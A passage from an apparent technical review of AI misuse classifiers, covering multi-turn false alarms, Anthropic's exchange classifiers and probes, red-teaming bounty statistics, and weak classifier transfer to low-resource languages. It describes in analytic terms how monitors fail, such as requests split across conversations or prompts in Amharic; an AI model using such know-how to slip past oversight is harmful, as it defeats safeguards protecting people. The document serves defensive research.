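| Ma and colleagues | Attacks, counted as successful if the model gives a harmful answer | Single messages from XSTest | Attacks of up to 7 turns |
| Sheta and colleagues | 537 human-written attacks; 149 confirmed automated successes | 2,000 real conversations, matched in length to the human-written attacks | 580 of the harmless conversations are long |
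| Leng and colleagues | Prompt sequences written to be hateful; finished stories that people judged hateful | Matched harmless stories | 2 to 5 panels |

Ma and colleagues report that THRD wrongly refused 12.4% of harmless XSTest messages on Qwen2.5-7B, compared with 9.6% for the model alone. Because these are single messages, the test can't measure false alarms caused by accumulated conversation history or the drawbacks of permanent refusal. Hu, Salih and colleagues included long harmless conversations but give only an overall false-positive rate. That rate corresponds to about 230 false alarms, so the classifier could in theory have flagged most of the 278 long conversations.

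If the harmful conversations in a test are longer than the harmless ones, a classifier can succeed by counting messages. In CoSafe, a dataset that Mishra, Chukkapalli and Naik examined, every harmful conversation has three user messages and every harmless one has a single message, so the number of messages alone gives an AUROC of 1.0.

Harmless conversations written by a language model can also make a detector look far better than it is. GradSafe had an AUROC of 0.98 with three-message windows when tested against 183 synthetic conversations about subjects such as cooking and travel. At the threshold chosen in that test, it flagged 8.7% of the synthetic conversations but 90.9% of the real ones from WildChat. Sheta and colleagues deliberately kept some real conversations that contained attempts at manipulation, but these can hardly account for nine tenths of the set. Mishra, Chukkapalli and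 Naik also used real chats to measure false alarms, but they removed those with unsafe keywords, which probably excluded many of the harmless conversations most likely to be flagged.

A statistical guarantee doesn't remove this dependence. *Conf-Guard* (2026) uses conformal prediction. In its basic form, this method sets the threshold at the k-th smallest score among n harmless conversations, where k is (1−α)(n+1) rounded up and α is the allowed false-alarm rate. With 999 conversations and α = 1%, the threshold is the 990th smallest score. A new harmless conversation then has at most a 1% chance of scoring higher, provided it comes from the same distribution as the others. *Conf-Guard* has a language model simulate harmless conversations by asking clear questions about a given topic, and a guarantee based on them may not hold for real users.

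### False alarms and retained conversations

A false-positive rate that is tolerable for one message may be too high for a conversation. If a classifier wrongly flags 1% of harmless turns and its errors are independent, about 18% of harmless 20-turn conversations will get at least one flag. The percentage is lower when the classifier rereads the whole history at each turn, because its errors overlap. Operators can control this percentage by choosing a threshold based on the highest score each harmless conversation reaches. Sheta and colleagues recommend thresholds that depend on length, because long conversations have more chances to score high.

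Permanent refusal makes each error worse for users. With a 1% chance of a false refusal per turn, users would lose 1% of their answers if each refusal affected only one turn, but about 10% over 20 turns if the first refusal ended all help. Pramod and colleagues allow their monitors to flag 10% of harmless conversations, which would also be a serious problem in ordinary use. If one conversation in 1,000 were harmful, a monitor with 96% recall would raise about 104 false alarms for every correct one.

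These errors would probably most often affect people who study a sensitive subject in depth. A novelist or student who asks one detailed question after another collects related information, just as someone with a harmful purpose would. *Useless but Safe?* (2026) tests models on questions that look harmful but have a harmless purpose, which the user explains over later turns. It argues that a model should revise its assessment as the user explains, which permanent refusal rules out. Mishra, Chukkapalli and Naik suggest that an operator first warn the user and ask what they intend, and end the conversation only if the risk persists.

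None of these designs helps if the parts arrive in separate conversations and the classifier reads only one. Counting flags per account doesn't help either if no part is suspicious enough to be flagged. *Magnet* (2026) therefore argues for monitoring each user instead of each conversation. That is difficult even when the data is available. *Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries* (2025) describes a monitor that looks for patterns across a user's conversations, but it still often missed divided requests. A provider also cannot see what the same person asks through another account or another company's service.

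To monitor users across conversations, a provider has to keep what they wrote and search it for hidden purposes. Pramod and colleagues describe even a monitor for single conversations as a form of surveillance. *Cross-Session Decomposition Attacks* (2026), which proposes a way to search past conversations for related requests, raises questions about consent, how long to keep the data and who may read it. It presents the method as an aid to monitoring and triage, not a complete defence. Storing summaries instead of messages would preserve less of what people wrote. But a summary of intent is a guess about someone's purposes, which may be more sensitive than the messages and harder for that person to correct.

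## Judging the reply together with the request

Even a classifier that reads all of a user's messages has no access to the model's replies, and some content is harmful only when a request and its reply are combined. For example, if the school's homework helper answers "B, D, A, C", the reply is harmless unless the pupil's message contained questions from an exam still in progress. Anthropic's constitutional classifiers originally classified requests and replies separately, but now classify them together.

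### Classifiers trained from written rules

The name comes from a "constitution", a set of plain-language rules about what the model may and may not help with. According to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, the rules allow help with college chemistry homework, for example, but not with making chemical weapons. Anthropic generates synthetic texts from the rules and trains the classifiers on them. This lets a developer produce both allowed and forbidden examples that real users seldom send. But the training doesn't cover kinds of text that the generator never produces.

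In the first version, from early 2025, one classifier judged the user's prompt and another judged the reply without the prompt. In its announcement, Anthropic describes a test with 10,000 synthetic prompts designed to manipulate Claude 3.5 Sonnet into giving harmful answers. The classifiers reduced the share that succeeded from 86% to 4.4%.

An early prototype of the classifiers in *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) refused too many harmless requests and cost too much to run, so the researchers reset the thresholds and added more varied training texts. On 5,000 random conversations from Claude.ai, the improved classifiers raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 more refusals. They added 23.7% to the cost of running the model.

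*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes further testing, which showed that classifiers judging the request and the reply separately could miss content whose meaning depended on both.

### Rescoring the reply as it grows

Cunningham and colleagues replaced the two classifiers with a single exchange classifier. It first scores the prompt x on its own. While the model writes its reply, the classifier scores the exchange again after each new batch of tokens:

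$$s_0=f(x),\qquad s_t=f(x,\,y_1,\dots,y_t)$$

Here y₁ to y_t are the tokens of the reply so far. If any score exceeds the threshold, the system stops the reply. Each check covers the prompt and the whole reply up to that point, but the classifier stores its earlier computations, so it has to process only the new tokens.

Judging the reply together with the request supplies the missing information. Cunningham and colleagues found that this required no special training, since their ordinary input classifier already worked well on whole exchanges. However, the exchange classifier was a fine-tuned version of Claude Haiku 3.5, a larger model than the old output classifier, and using it to check replies made the new system about 50% more expensive than the old one.

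### Thirteen vulnerabilities against two

Cunningham and colleagues compared the systems by red-teaming, in which people attack a system to find its weaknesses. Participants received eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons and could earn $25,000 or more for one approach that worked across them. Language models graded the answers against lists of key points. An approach counted as a high-risk vulnerability if it produced answers to at least six of the eight questions, each at least half as detailed as an unguarded model's answer.

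Participants found 13 high-risk vulnerabilities in 695,000 queries to the older system and 2 in 226,000 queries to the exchange classifier. The rate fell by about half, from 18.7 to 8.8 per million queries.

These counts are too small to establish an improvement. The exchange classifier received 24.5% of all the queries. If the two systems were equally hard to defeat, each of the 15 vulnerabilities would have had a 24.5% chance of being in the exchange classifier, which gives an expected number of 3.7. The chance of finding two or fewer would be

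$$\sum_{k=0}^{2}\binom{15}{k}(0.245)^k(0.755)^{15-k}\approx 0.25$$

A result at least this favourable would occur one time in four even if the new system were no better. The 95% interval for the ratio of the new rate to the old one runs from 0.05 to 2.1, so the true rate could have fallen by a factor of 19 or doubled. This range may be too narrow, because it assumes that the discoveries were independent, but one participant's success can lead to several similar reports. Anthropic would have needed about 1.8 million queries against each system to have an 80% chance of confirming a difference of the observed size.

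The two systems also differed in more than the classifier's input. The older system guarded Claude Sonnet 3.7, while the exchange classifier guarded Claude Opus 4. Cunningham and colleagues expect this to matter little, because the first study found that robustness depended mainly on the classifiers. They don't separate the effect of reading both sides from the effect of checking replies with a larger model.

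Cunningham and colleagues set both systems to refuse 0.1% of conversations in WildChat, a collection of real chatbot logs, so any improvement did not come from refusing more often. On Anthropic's own traffic, the exchange classifier refused 0.038% of queries and the older system 0.073%.

The time participants needed provides some further evidence. Four of the 13 approaches against the older system worked on all eight questions, and finding them took 27 hours on average. Only one approach against the exchange classifier worked on all eight, and finding it took 100 hours. If the two systems were equally strong and each hour of searching had the same chance of success, one search would take this much longer than the average of the other four about 7% of the time.

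However, participants reported their own hours, and the averages leave out everyone who searched and found nothing. The exchange classifier's other vulnerability must have taken less than 30 hours to find, since Cunningham and colleagues give 30 hours as the longest minimum time for any of their systems. The 100 hours may therefore reflect how one search went more than how hard the classifier is to break.

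### A cheap first stage

To reduce computation, Cunningham and colleagues next built a cascade. A small exchange classifier screens all traffic and passes suspicious exchanges, about 10% of the total, to a larger classifier, which makes the final decision. In production the whole system refused only 0.036% of queries, or about 36 of every 10,000 exchanges that reached the second stage.

A false alarm in the first stage uses some extra computation but doesn't affect the user. As in OpenAI's chained classifiers, the second stage never checks an unsafe exchange that the first stage misses. If the first stage sends 98% of unsafe exchanges to the second, and the second catches 95% of those, the system catches about 93% of all unsafe exchanges.

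The small classifier uses about a third as much compute as the large one. Running the small one on all traffic and the large one on a tenth of it uses 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43 times as much compute as running the large one on everything. Compute actually fell by more, a factor of 5.4 compared with the first exchange classifier, but a newer model and more efficient software accounted for a factor of 3.

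Participants in the reward programme made 569,000 queries and found five high-risk vulnerabilities in the cascade, none of which worked on all eight questions. Experts outside the programme found universal bypasses using automated tools and considerable effort, so a reward programme can miss weaknesses that better-equipped attackers would find.

### A probe inside the guarded model

Most of the remaining computation came from running the small classifier on all traffic. The final version replaces that classifier with a linear probe. The guarded model already computes activations for every token it reads or writes, and the probe only multiplies these by learned weights and adds the results. In *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, Cunningham, Peng and colleagues had found that such probes performed about as well as a separate classifier 2% of the size of the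 guarded model, with almost no extra computation. In one example from the later paper, a probe needs about 377,000 operations per token and a small separate classifier needs about 8 billion.

The probe calculates a logit for each token, which is a score in log-odds. During training, it averages the logits over the last 16 tokens before converting the result into a probability:

$$z_t=w^\top h_t+b,\qquad \bar z_t=\frac{1}{16}\sum_{k=0}^{15}z_{t-k},\qquad s_t=\sigma(\bar z_t)$$

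Here h_t contains the activations from all layers of the model at token t, and w and b are learned.

Averaging the logits prevents one odd token from stopping a harmless reply. Suppose 15 tokens have a logit of −4 and one has a logit of 6. That token alone would score 0.998, but the average logit is −3.4, which gives a score of 0.03. If all 16 tokens have a logit of 2, the score is 0.88, even though no single token stands out. Averaging matters more for a probe that scores every token than for a classifier that scores a text once, because a random spike is more likely to cross the threshold somewhere in 1,000 token scores than in a single score.

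Averaging over too many tokens would hide a short harmful passage among harmless ones. In tests, a window of about 16 tokens worked best. In production, the probe uses a running average that gives recent tokens more weight, because this requires storing only one number.

Training the probe is also difficult because each label applies to a whole exchange. A harmful exchange and a harmless one may begin with the same harmless words. With an ordinary loss function, the probe would learn to score that shared opening near 0.5, because half of its labels are "harmful". Cunningham and colleagues instead weight each token's loss in proportion to the exponential of its averaged logit, so a token with an averaged logit of 3 counts about 1,100 times as much as one at −4. In a harmful exchange, the probe can then give the opening a low score while barely increasing the loss, provided that it gives a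 later passage a high one. In a harmless exchange, any confident alarm dominates the loss, so training strongly discourages false alarms.

On about 7,000 exchanges from earlier red-teaming, the probe alone did almost as well as a separate classifier based on Claude Haiku 4.5, but it flagged more harmless scientific requests. The two tended to make different mistakes, and a weighted average of their logits worked better than either alone. Cunningham and colleagues chose the weights on the same exchanges they used for testing, which inflates the result, although equal weights did nearly as well.

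### The final system

In the final system, the probe screens every exchange and escalates about 5.5% of them to the Haiku 4.5 classifier. The decision then depends on a combined logit, weighted 0.55 for the probe and 0.45 for the classifier. The next table compares the four systems, with 95% intervals calculated from the counts.

| System | Guarded model in red-teaming | High-risk vulnerabilities | Per million queries | Relative cost | Production refusals |
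|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 13 in 695,000 | 18.7 (10 to 32) | 100 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | Claude Opus 4 | 2 in 226,000 | 8.8 (1 to 32) | 150 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | Claude Opus 4 | 5 in 569,000 | 8.8 (3 to 21) | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe and classifier | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1 in 198,000 | 5.1 (0.1 to 28) | 3.5 | 0.050% |

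The final system requires about 40 times less computation than the first exchange classifier. This is the clearest gain, and it does not depend on rare events. Anthropic reports that the system adds about 1% to the computation needed to run Claude Opus 4.

After more than 1,700 hours of red-teaming, the final system also had the lowest rate of vulnerabilities, and no participant found an approach that worked on all eight questions. But that rate is based on only one discovered vulnerability, and its uncertainty interval includes the rates of all the other systems.

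The case for exchange classifiers is somewhat stronger if the last three systems are grouped together. They had 8 vulnerabilities in 993,000 queries, and the same binomial test against the older system gives a one-sided p of about 0.045. The evidence is still weak because grouping the systems after seeing the results makes a low p easier to get. For the last two systems, Anthropic also replaced half of the questions, gave participants sample questions and grading lists, and reduced the rewards for approaches that worked on fewer questions. The sample questions probably made the attackers more effective, but the lower rewards may have discouraged some reports.

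The refusal rates are also hard to compare. The final system flagged 0.05% of traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 in December 2025, in a trial that recorded its verdicts without acting on them. In its announcement, Anthropic calls this the refusal rate on harmless queries and an 87% drop from the first version's 0.38%. But the paper's 0.05% covers all queries, including any that the system was right to flag, and the 0.38% was an increase in refusals measured on a small sample of conversations. In the table, where the figures are more comparable, the final system's refusal rate is about a third lower than that of separate classifiers and slightly higher than those of the two systems before it.

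All of these tests concern CBRN content, and Anthropic ran them on its own system. They don't measure how well the classifiers handle other subjects, or what share of harmful requests the classifiers miss in ordinary traffic. Anthropic doesn't rely on these classifiers alone. Its May 2025 safeguards report also describes more powerful classifiers that look for possible bypasses offline, after the conversation.

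### Probes at other companies

Google uses probes in Gemini to detect attempts at cyberattacks. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) study probes that read the user's input but not the reply. One of their best cascades consulted Gemini 2.5 Flash only when the probe was uncertain. It used roughly a fiftieth of the computation of Flash alone and made fewer weighted errors, though the margins of error were wide.

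The probes generalised poorly from short texts to long ones. Training on long texts would have cost more than ten times as much, so Kramár and colleagues redesigned the probe to keep the highest token scores instead of averaging over the whole text. That way, a short harmful passage still counts in a long document. The change improved results on long texts, but none of their methods substantially reduced the success of attackers who adapted to the probe. Anthropic argues that a model's internal activations are much harder for attackers to manipulate than its output. The Gemini results suggest that this advantage has limits, at least for probes that read only the input.

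In *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (Alfano, Stein and colleagues, 2026), the start-up Reflection AI tested a probe with a longer memory. The probe updates a stored state at every token, so its score can depend on much earlier parts of the session. It was trained on sessions in which an AI agent used software tools, with each request, action or explanation labelled separately. With thresholds meant to flag at most 5% of harmless sessions, it caught 93.1% of harmful passages. A similar probe without memory caught 83.3%, and Kimi K3, a general language model reading the text, caught 72.7%.

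The probe's advantage over Kimi K3 nearly disappears in flagging whole sessions, where the probe caught 94.1% and Kimi K3 92.6%. The probe was mainly better at locating the harm, but it also flagged more harmless passages (10.8% against 7.2%). A language model supplied the labels, and the probe was trained on labels of the same kind, while Kimi K3 had only instructions.

Locating harm matters for an exchange classifier because a harmful request may get a harmless reply, such as a refusal. In a matched comparison, Alfano and colleagues trained one probe with a label for each passage and another with a single label for each session. They measured the AUROC for false-positive rates up to 10%, rescaled so that guessing gives 0.5. The passage-labelled probe scored 0.900 at identifying harmful requests, while the session-labelled probe scored only 0.641. For whole sessions, the session-labelled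 probe did slightly better, with 0.958 against 0.947. A developer who only wants to stop harmful exchanges can therefore use the cheaper session labels, but one who wants to let a safe refusal through needs passage labels.

The training data still limited the results. With stricter thresholds, meant to flag 1% of harmless sessions, the probe caught 92.1% of harmful sessions from Reflection AI's synthetic collection but only 72.7% of those from deployment.

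### The release decision of November 2026

On November 30, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had paused the general release of new frontier models until it could improve its misuse classifiers. CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) quotes him as writing that the classifiers were "not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require".

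In the same essay, Amodei announced a separate decision to delay training Anthropic's next model by at least six weeks. Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, reports that the delay was meant to improve security and alignment and that no specific incident prompted it.

The pause may have been needed even if the classifiers had not become worse. If a more capable model can give more dangerous help, each miss does more harm, and a miss rate that was acceptable for Claude Sonnet 4.5 may be too high for its successors. But the quoted passage doesn't specify the required standard or the kinds of misuse it covers, so we can't tell from it whether the classifiers missed too much, flagged too many harmless requests or did not yet cover something the new models can do.

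## Why classifiers transfer unevenly between languages

Even when a classifier reads the right messages and reply, it can misjudge them because of their language. Most developers lack labelled examples in some of the languages their users write, so they rely on cross-lingual transfer, in which a classifier applies what it learned from labelled data in one language to text in another. This tends to work well from English to French or Spanish, but much less well for low-resource languages, which have little text or labelled data for training.

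Suppose someone sends a threat in Nepali to a chatbot whose classifier was trained on labeled English text. A tokenizer splits the message into pieces, and the classifier's underlying language model turns the pieces into activations. A decision boundary learned from English turns the activations into a score, and the system compares the score with the same threshold it uses for every language. Any of these steps can fail, and a remedy helps only if it addresses the step that failed.

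### Cutting the text into tokens

Developers build a tokenizer from a sample of text. A common method starts with single bytes and repeatedly merges the neighbouring pair that occurs most often, so frequent words become single tokens and rare words stay in fragments. If the sample is mostly English, Nepali words stay in fragments. Tokenizer fertility measures how badly a language fares. Lundin, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Token Tax*, define it as

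$$F=\frac{T}{W}$$

where T is the number of tokens and W the number of words. Regmi, Pudasaini and Pun (2026), in *Vowel Signs Are Not Letters*, measured the fertility of released tokenizers on the same articles in Nepali and English.

| Tokenizer | Nepali, tokens per word | English, tokens per word |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 10.97 | 1.28 |
| Qwen2.5 | 6.57 | 1.26 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 4.29 | 1.23 |
| Llama 3 | 3.76 | 1.24 |
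| Gemma 2 | 3.13 | 1.28 |
| GPT-4o | 2.32 | 1.23 |

A shortage of Nepali text explains only part of this. Nepali writes most vowels as marks attached to a consonant. Many tokenizers first split text into words with a rule, inherited from GPT-2, that accepts letters but not marks. The rule breaks a Nepali word at every vowel sign, and later merges can't cross the breaks, so the word for "Nepali" is split into six pieces. With this rule, Nepali needs at least 4.67 tokens per word, however much Nepali the sample contains. When Regmi and colleagues raised the Nepali share of the sample from 5% to 95%, the number of tokens per word changed by only 1.7%. With a rule that accepts the marks, it changed by 33.9%. The researchers found letter-only rules in 63% of the popular text-generation models they could classify.

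The vowel-sign problem affects many South and Southeast Asian scripts but not every low-resource language. Swahili uses the Latin alphabet, and Unicode encodes each Amharic syllable as a single letter. Scarce training text is a more likely cause of high fertility in those two languages.

High fertility makes any limit counted in tokens cover less text. The conversation classifier of Hu, Salih and colleagues cuts off each turn at 256 tokens. With Qwen2.5's tokenizer, that would be about 203 English words but only 39 Nepali ones. Anthropic's probe averages its scores over 16 tokens, which with the same tokenizer would be about 13 English words or fewer than three Nepali ones. Averaging that reduces the effect of odd words in English might therefore do very little in Nepali.

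Fragments may also make a text harder for a model to interpret, but this is less certain. Lundin and colleagues compared fertility with accuracy on exam questions in 16 African languages, using ten language models and five subjects. Accuracy fell as fertility rose in all 50 combinations of model and subject, but only 12 of these trends remained statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. Languages with little training data also tend to have high fertility, so the study can't separate the two effects.

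Regmi and colleagues isolated the tokenizer's effect in a small experiment by training language models that differed only in their tokenizer. With the same number of training tokens, the model with the corrected tokenizer predicted unseen Nepali text 4.4% better, but it had also been trained on more text. When the other model was trained on the same text, which took 59% more computation, the gap shrank to about 0.7%. That remaining gap could be chance because each model was trained only once. The uncorrected tokenizer seems to have done most of its harm by fitting less text into the same number of tokens. None of this work measured safety classification.

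### Representations from pretraining

A classifier built from a general language model gets most of its knowledge of languages from pretraining, when the model learns to predict large amounts of unlabelled text. If the model has seen a lot of Nepali, a threat in Nepali and its English translation may produce similar activations in the layers that matter for safety. If it has seen little, those activations may have almost nothing in common, in which case what the classifier later learns about English threats won't apply to Nepali ones.

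*When Safety Speaks a Language* (2026) compared the internal features that respond to harmful and harmless text in different languages. It measured overlap as the number of features two languages share divided by the number that appear in either. The overlap was below 0.1 in every model's early layers and highest in the middle layers. But the safety signal in Llama and Gemma was strongest in late layers, where Llama's overlap for harmful text was at most 0.081. Qwen's features were more widely shared, with an overlap of up to 0.515 between Arabic and Russian for harmful text. In some models, a developer who picks the layer that works best in English may therefore be picking one that transfers poorly.

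### One boundary and one threshold

A simple model shows how these losses reach the final decision. Let the score of a text in language ℓ be

$$s=c_\ell+a_\ell u+\varepsilon$$

where u is 1 for an unsafe text and 0 for a harmless one, and ε is random variation with a standard deviation of 1. The average harmless text in the language scores c, and the average unsafe text scores higher by a.

Activations for Nepali differ from those for English in many ways unrelated to harm. If the boundary depends on any of these differences, Nepali texts all score higher or all score lower than their English equivalents. This is a score shift, and it changes c. If the model represents harm more weakly in Nepali, or if the boundary depends on cues that exist only in English, the gap a shrinks, which is a loss of separation.

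*HaloGuard 1.0* reports both kinds of error. In preliminary tests, the classifier missed far more harmful prompts in translation than in English. In an early design, the training data included translations of harmful texts but not of harmless ones, so the classifier learned to treat non-Latin script as a sign of harm and confidently flagged a Chinese sentence about nice weather. The missed prompts could have been due to a shift, a loss of separation or both, while the false flag came from an upward shift caused by the labels.

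An operator who checks a threshold only in English will not see how it performs in other languages. *Lost in Translation, Not in Confidence* (2026), a study of calibration in multilingual decision models, warns that such thresholds give speakers of lower-resource languages much less reliable decisions, with no sign that anything is wrong.

The two problems can also occur together. Suppose c is 0 and a is 3 in English, and a threshold of 2.33 gives 75% recall with 1% false positives. In another language, c is −1 and a is 1.5, so recall at the same threshold is only 3%. Lowering the threshold by 1 brings the false-positive rate back to 1% and raises recall to 20%. Four fifths of the unsafe texts still get through, but the operator might conclude that the threshold was the problem because the classifier now catches six times as many.

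### The case for a score shift

Aziz, Hanif and Koto (2026), in *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures*, argue that harmful and harmless prompts often remain distinguishable in low-resource languages and that the main change is a shift in their scores. They studied three chat models (Qwen2.5-7B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B) in 23 languages, grouped by their share of Common Crawl, a large archive of web pages. The ten high-resource languages each had more than 1%, and the six low-resource languages (Swahili, Amharic, Burmese, Khmer, Sinhala and Yoruba) each had less than 0.1%.

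On average, the models refused 87.9% of harmful prompts in the high-resource languages, 78.9% in the seven languages in between and 43.9% in the low-resource languages. A refusal rate may be low because the model's activations don't distinguish harmful prompts from harmless ones, or because they do but don't trigger a refusal.

To find out which, Aziz and colleagues scored prompts along a harmfulness direction, as Schwarz's probes did. If μ is the average of the last-token activations h(x) for harmful (H) or harmless (N) prompts in language ℓ, the direction, scaled to length 1, and the score are

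$$v_\ell=\frac{\mu_{\ell,H}-\mu_{\ell,N}}{\lVert\mu_{\ell,H}-\mu_{\ell,N}\rVert},\qquad s(x)=h(x)^\top v$$

For the main test they used one direction v, calculated from all ten high-resource languages together.

Suppose activations consisted of only two numbers, with averages of (4, 3) for harmful prompts and (1, −1) for harmless ones. Dividing the difference, (3, 4), by its length, 5, gives the direction (0.6, 0.8). The average harmful prompt scores 4.8 along this direction and the average harmless one −0.2, so a threshold halfway between them is 2.3. In a low-resource language, the averages might be (1, 2) and (−1, 0), which score 2.2 and −0.6. The average harmful prompt then falls just below the threshold, although it still scores well above the average harmless one.

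Aziz and colleagues found much the same pattern in 23 languages. The direction from high-resource languages ranked harmful prompts above harmless ones far better than chance in all of them, with an AUROC above 0.85 in most. But harmful prompts in low-resource languages scored lower on average. Resetting the threshold with one or two harmful and harmless examples from the language often improved F1, especially for Qwen and Llama. Calculating a new direction from the same examples usually worked less well than keeping the high-resource direction and resetting its threshold.

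The refusal rates fit a loss of separation between harmful and harmless prompts better than a score shift. If low-resource prompts only scored lower, the models should have refused fewer prompts of both kinds. They did refuse fewer harmful prompts, but refusals of harmless ones rose from about 1% in high-resource languages to 9.8% in low-resource ones. Yoruba accounts for part of that rise, and the language model that judged the responses tended to count too many as refusals.

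An AUROC of 0.85 also allows many errors. In the bell-curve example from the first section, an AUROC of 0.86 gave only 20% recall at a 1% false-positive rate. Aziz and colleagues also tested a classifier that combined ten directions and some local examples. In low-resource languages, its average F1 was 0.91 for Gemma, 0.84 for Qwen and 0.80 for Llama. Flagging every prompt would have given about 0.70, because slightly more than half of the test prompts are harmful. When the local examples came from a different low-resource language, Llama's F1 fell to 0.63, below the score for flagging everything. The evidence for a mere shift is therefore good for Gemma but weak for Llama.

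Google Translate produced the prompts in this main test, but the result doesn't depend entirely on machine translation. Aziz and colleagues also used two sets of harmful prompts that native speakers had translated, edited or written. On these, the best classifiers for Gemma had a balanced accuracy (the average of recall and the share of harmless prompts correctly passed) of 0.93 and 0.90. However, the harmless prompts again came from Alpaca, a collection of ordinary instructions that bear little resemblance to harmful requests.

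### The objection from hard negatives

Balani and Panda (2026) object in *Hard Negatives Reveal What Easy Negatives Hide* that such harmless prompts, which they call easy negatives, make the task too simple. A probe can separate Alpaca instructions from harmful requests by topic, vocabulary or form, as the probes of Schwarz and of Wang and colleagues did in English. If those cues remain after translation, the AUROC stays high whether or not the model represents harm in the new language.

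Balani and Panda trained probes on the English activations of two chat models, Qwen2.5-7B and Aya-Expanse-8B, and tested them on machine translations into nine languages. In the easy condition, the harmful prompts came from AdvBench, a standard collection of harmful requests, and the harmless ones from Alpaca. In the hard condition, both came from XSTest. Each condition had 200 harmful and 250 harmless prompts. The table gives the AUROC and chrF, a measure of translation quality. They calculated chrF by translating the hard prompts back into English and comparing short sequences of characters with the original, where 100 is a perfect match.

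| Language | Resource level | Qwen, easy | Qwen, hard | Aya, hard | chrF |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | source | 1.000 | 0.997 | 0.998 | 100 |
| French | high | 1.000 | 0.993 | 0.995 | 72.8 |
| Spanish | high | 1.000 | 0.990 | 0.992 | 76.6 |
| Mandarin | high | 0.999 | 0.964 | 0.974 | 62.4 |
| Vietnamese | middle | 1.000 | 0.981 | 0.990 | 67.6 |
| Arabic | middle | 1.000 | 0.961 | 0.965 | 67.7 |
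| Hindi | middle | 1.000 | 0.931 | 0.980 | 72.0 |
| Telugu | low | 0.998 | 0.791 | 0.804 | 68.6 |
| Swahili | low | 0.991 | 0.786 | 0.767 | 61.9 |
| Amharic | low | 0.977 | 0.561 | 0.547 | 55.5 |

On Qwen, the average drop in AUROC from easy to hard was 0.017 in high-resource languages, 0.042 in the middle group and 0.276 in low-resource languages. On Aya, the drops were 0.008, 0.019 and 0.251. The 95% interval for Amharic on Qwen runs from 0.496 to 0.601, so the probe may have done no better than guessing. A uniform shift in scores can't explain these drops, because it leaves the AUROC unchanged.

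In their account of the method, Balani and Panda incorrectly describe XSTest's 200 contrast prompts as safe requests that resemble unsafe ones. In *XSTest*, Röttger, Kirk and colleagues (2023) say that the 250 main prompts are safe and the 200 contrasts are unsafe. They made the contrasts by changing a few words, such as by turning a question about killing a computer process into one about killing a person. If both groups had been safe, comparing them would not have tested anything about harm. But Balani and Panda correctly treat the contrast prompts as harmful in their experiment, so the mistake seems to affect only the description.

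A more serious problem is that the two conditions differ in more than the harmless prompts. The harmful prompts also differ, since AdvBench contains instructions and XSTest contains short questions. The layers differ too, because Balani and Panda chose the layer that worked best in English for each condition. On Qwen, this was layer 13 for the easy prompts and layer 23 for the hard ones, and on Aya it was layer 3 and layer 20. If later layers share less between languages, as *When Safety Speaks a Language* reports for some models, part of the drop may come from reading a later layer. A cleaner test would change only the harmless prompts and keep the harmful prompts and the layer fixed.

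Balani and Panda trained each probe on all the English prompts and then tested it on translations of those same prompts. A probe could therefore do well in French by responding to a particular question it had already seen in English, without any general ability to detect harm. This means the high scores for French and Spanish may be too optimistic. The low scores for Amharic are more striking because the probes had the same advantage in that language.

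### Translation quality and fertility as explanations

Poor translation could produce the same pattern, since a garbled harmful prompt may no longer be harmful. Across the nine languages, lower chrF scores correlated with larger drops on Qwen (r = −0.75), but Amharic has by far the lowest chrF, and the correlation was no longer significant without it. Balani and Panda also compared three languages with nearly equal chrF. The drop was 0.208 for Telugu, 0.039 for Arabic and 0.019 for Vietnamese, so translation quality as chrF measures it can't explain the difference.

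However, chrF can miss an error that matters for XSTest. Of the 250 safe prompts, 50 rely on English words with two meanings or on figures of speech, such as "killing time". A word-for-word translation into a language without that idiom might sound violent or make no sense, yet it would translate back into perfect English. In the worst case, all 50 prompts would score above every harmful one. If the probe ranked the rest perfectly, the AUROC would then be 0.80. Idioms alone therefore can't explain the result for Amharic, and they could explain most of the drop for Swahili and Telugu only in this extreme case. Mandarin and Arabic presumably lack many of the same idioms, but their AUROC fell little.

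Balani and Panda next tested whether resource level still predicts the drop after controlling for chrF. The partial correlation was 0.70 on Qwen and 0.71 on Aya, with reported p-values of 0.038 and 0.032. These p-values don't account for chrF as an extra variable. With the usual correction, they are about 0.056 and 0.049, which is borderline.

Fertility, which Balani and Panda measure as tokens per word of the English original, explains some of the remaining pattern. Qwen's fertility is 1.07 for Mandarin, 5.16 for Amharic, 5.34 for Hindi and 8.19 for Telugu. Higher fertility went with larger drops on both models, though the correlation was not statistically significant on Qwen. After they accounted for both chrF and fertility, the partial correlation with resource level fell to 0.28 on Qwen and 0.42 on Aya, and neither was significant. Fertility itself was not a significant predictor either.

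Fertility alone doesn't explain the losses, because Hindi has slightly higher fertility than Amharic on Qwen but lost only 0.069, compared with Amharic's 0.416. With nine languages, three of them low-resource, the study can show that separation got much worse in those three, but not whether the cause was too little pretraining text, fragmented words or something else these languages have in common.

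### African languages and the lowest-resource tiers

Oppong, Sahil and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages*, studied Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili. Native speakers corrected the machine translations and also rewrote the prompts to suit local usage, which makes bad translation a less likely explanation. For each language, Oppong and colleagues calculated the difference d between the average activations for harmful and for safe prompts, and measured how much of the English difference it retains:

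$$\text{retained}_\ell=100\times\frac{d_{en}^\top d_\ell}{d_{en}^\top d_{en}}$$

In the simple model above, this is the gap a as a percentage of the English gap, if the boundary follows the English difference. The literal translations retained less than 10% in 11 of the 12 combinations of language and model for which the paper gives figures, and 27% in the other, Swahili in Llama. The locally rewritten prompts gave similar results, so unfamiliar local expressions were probably not the main cause.

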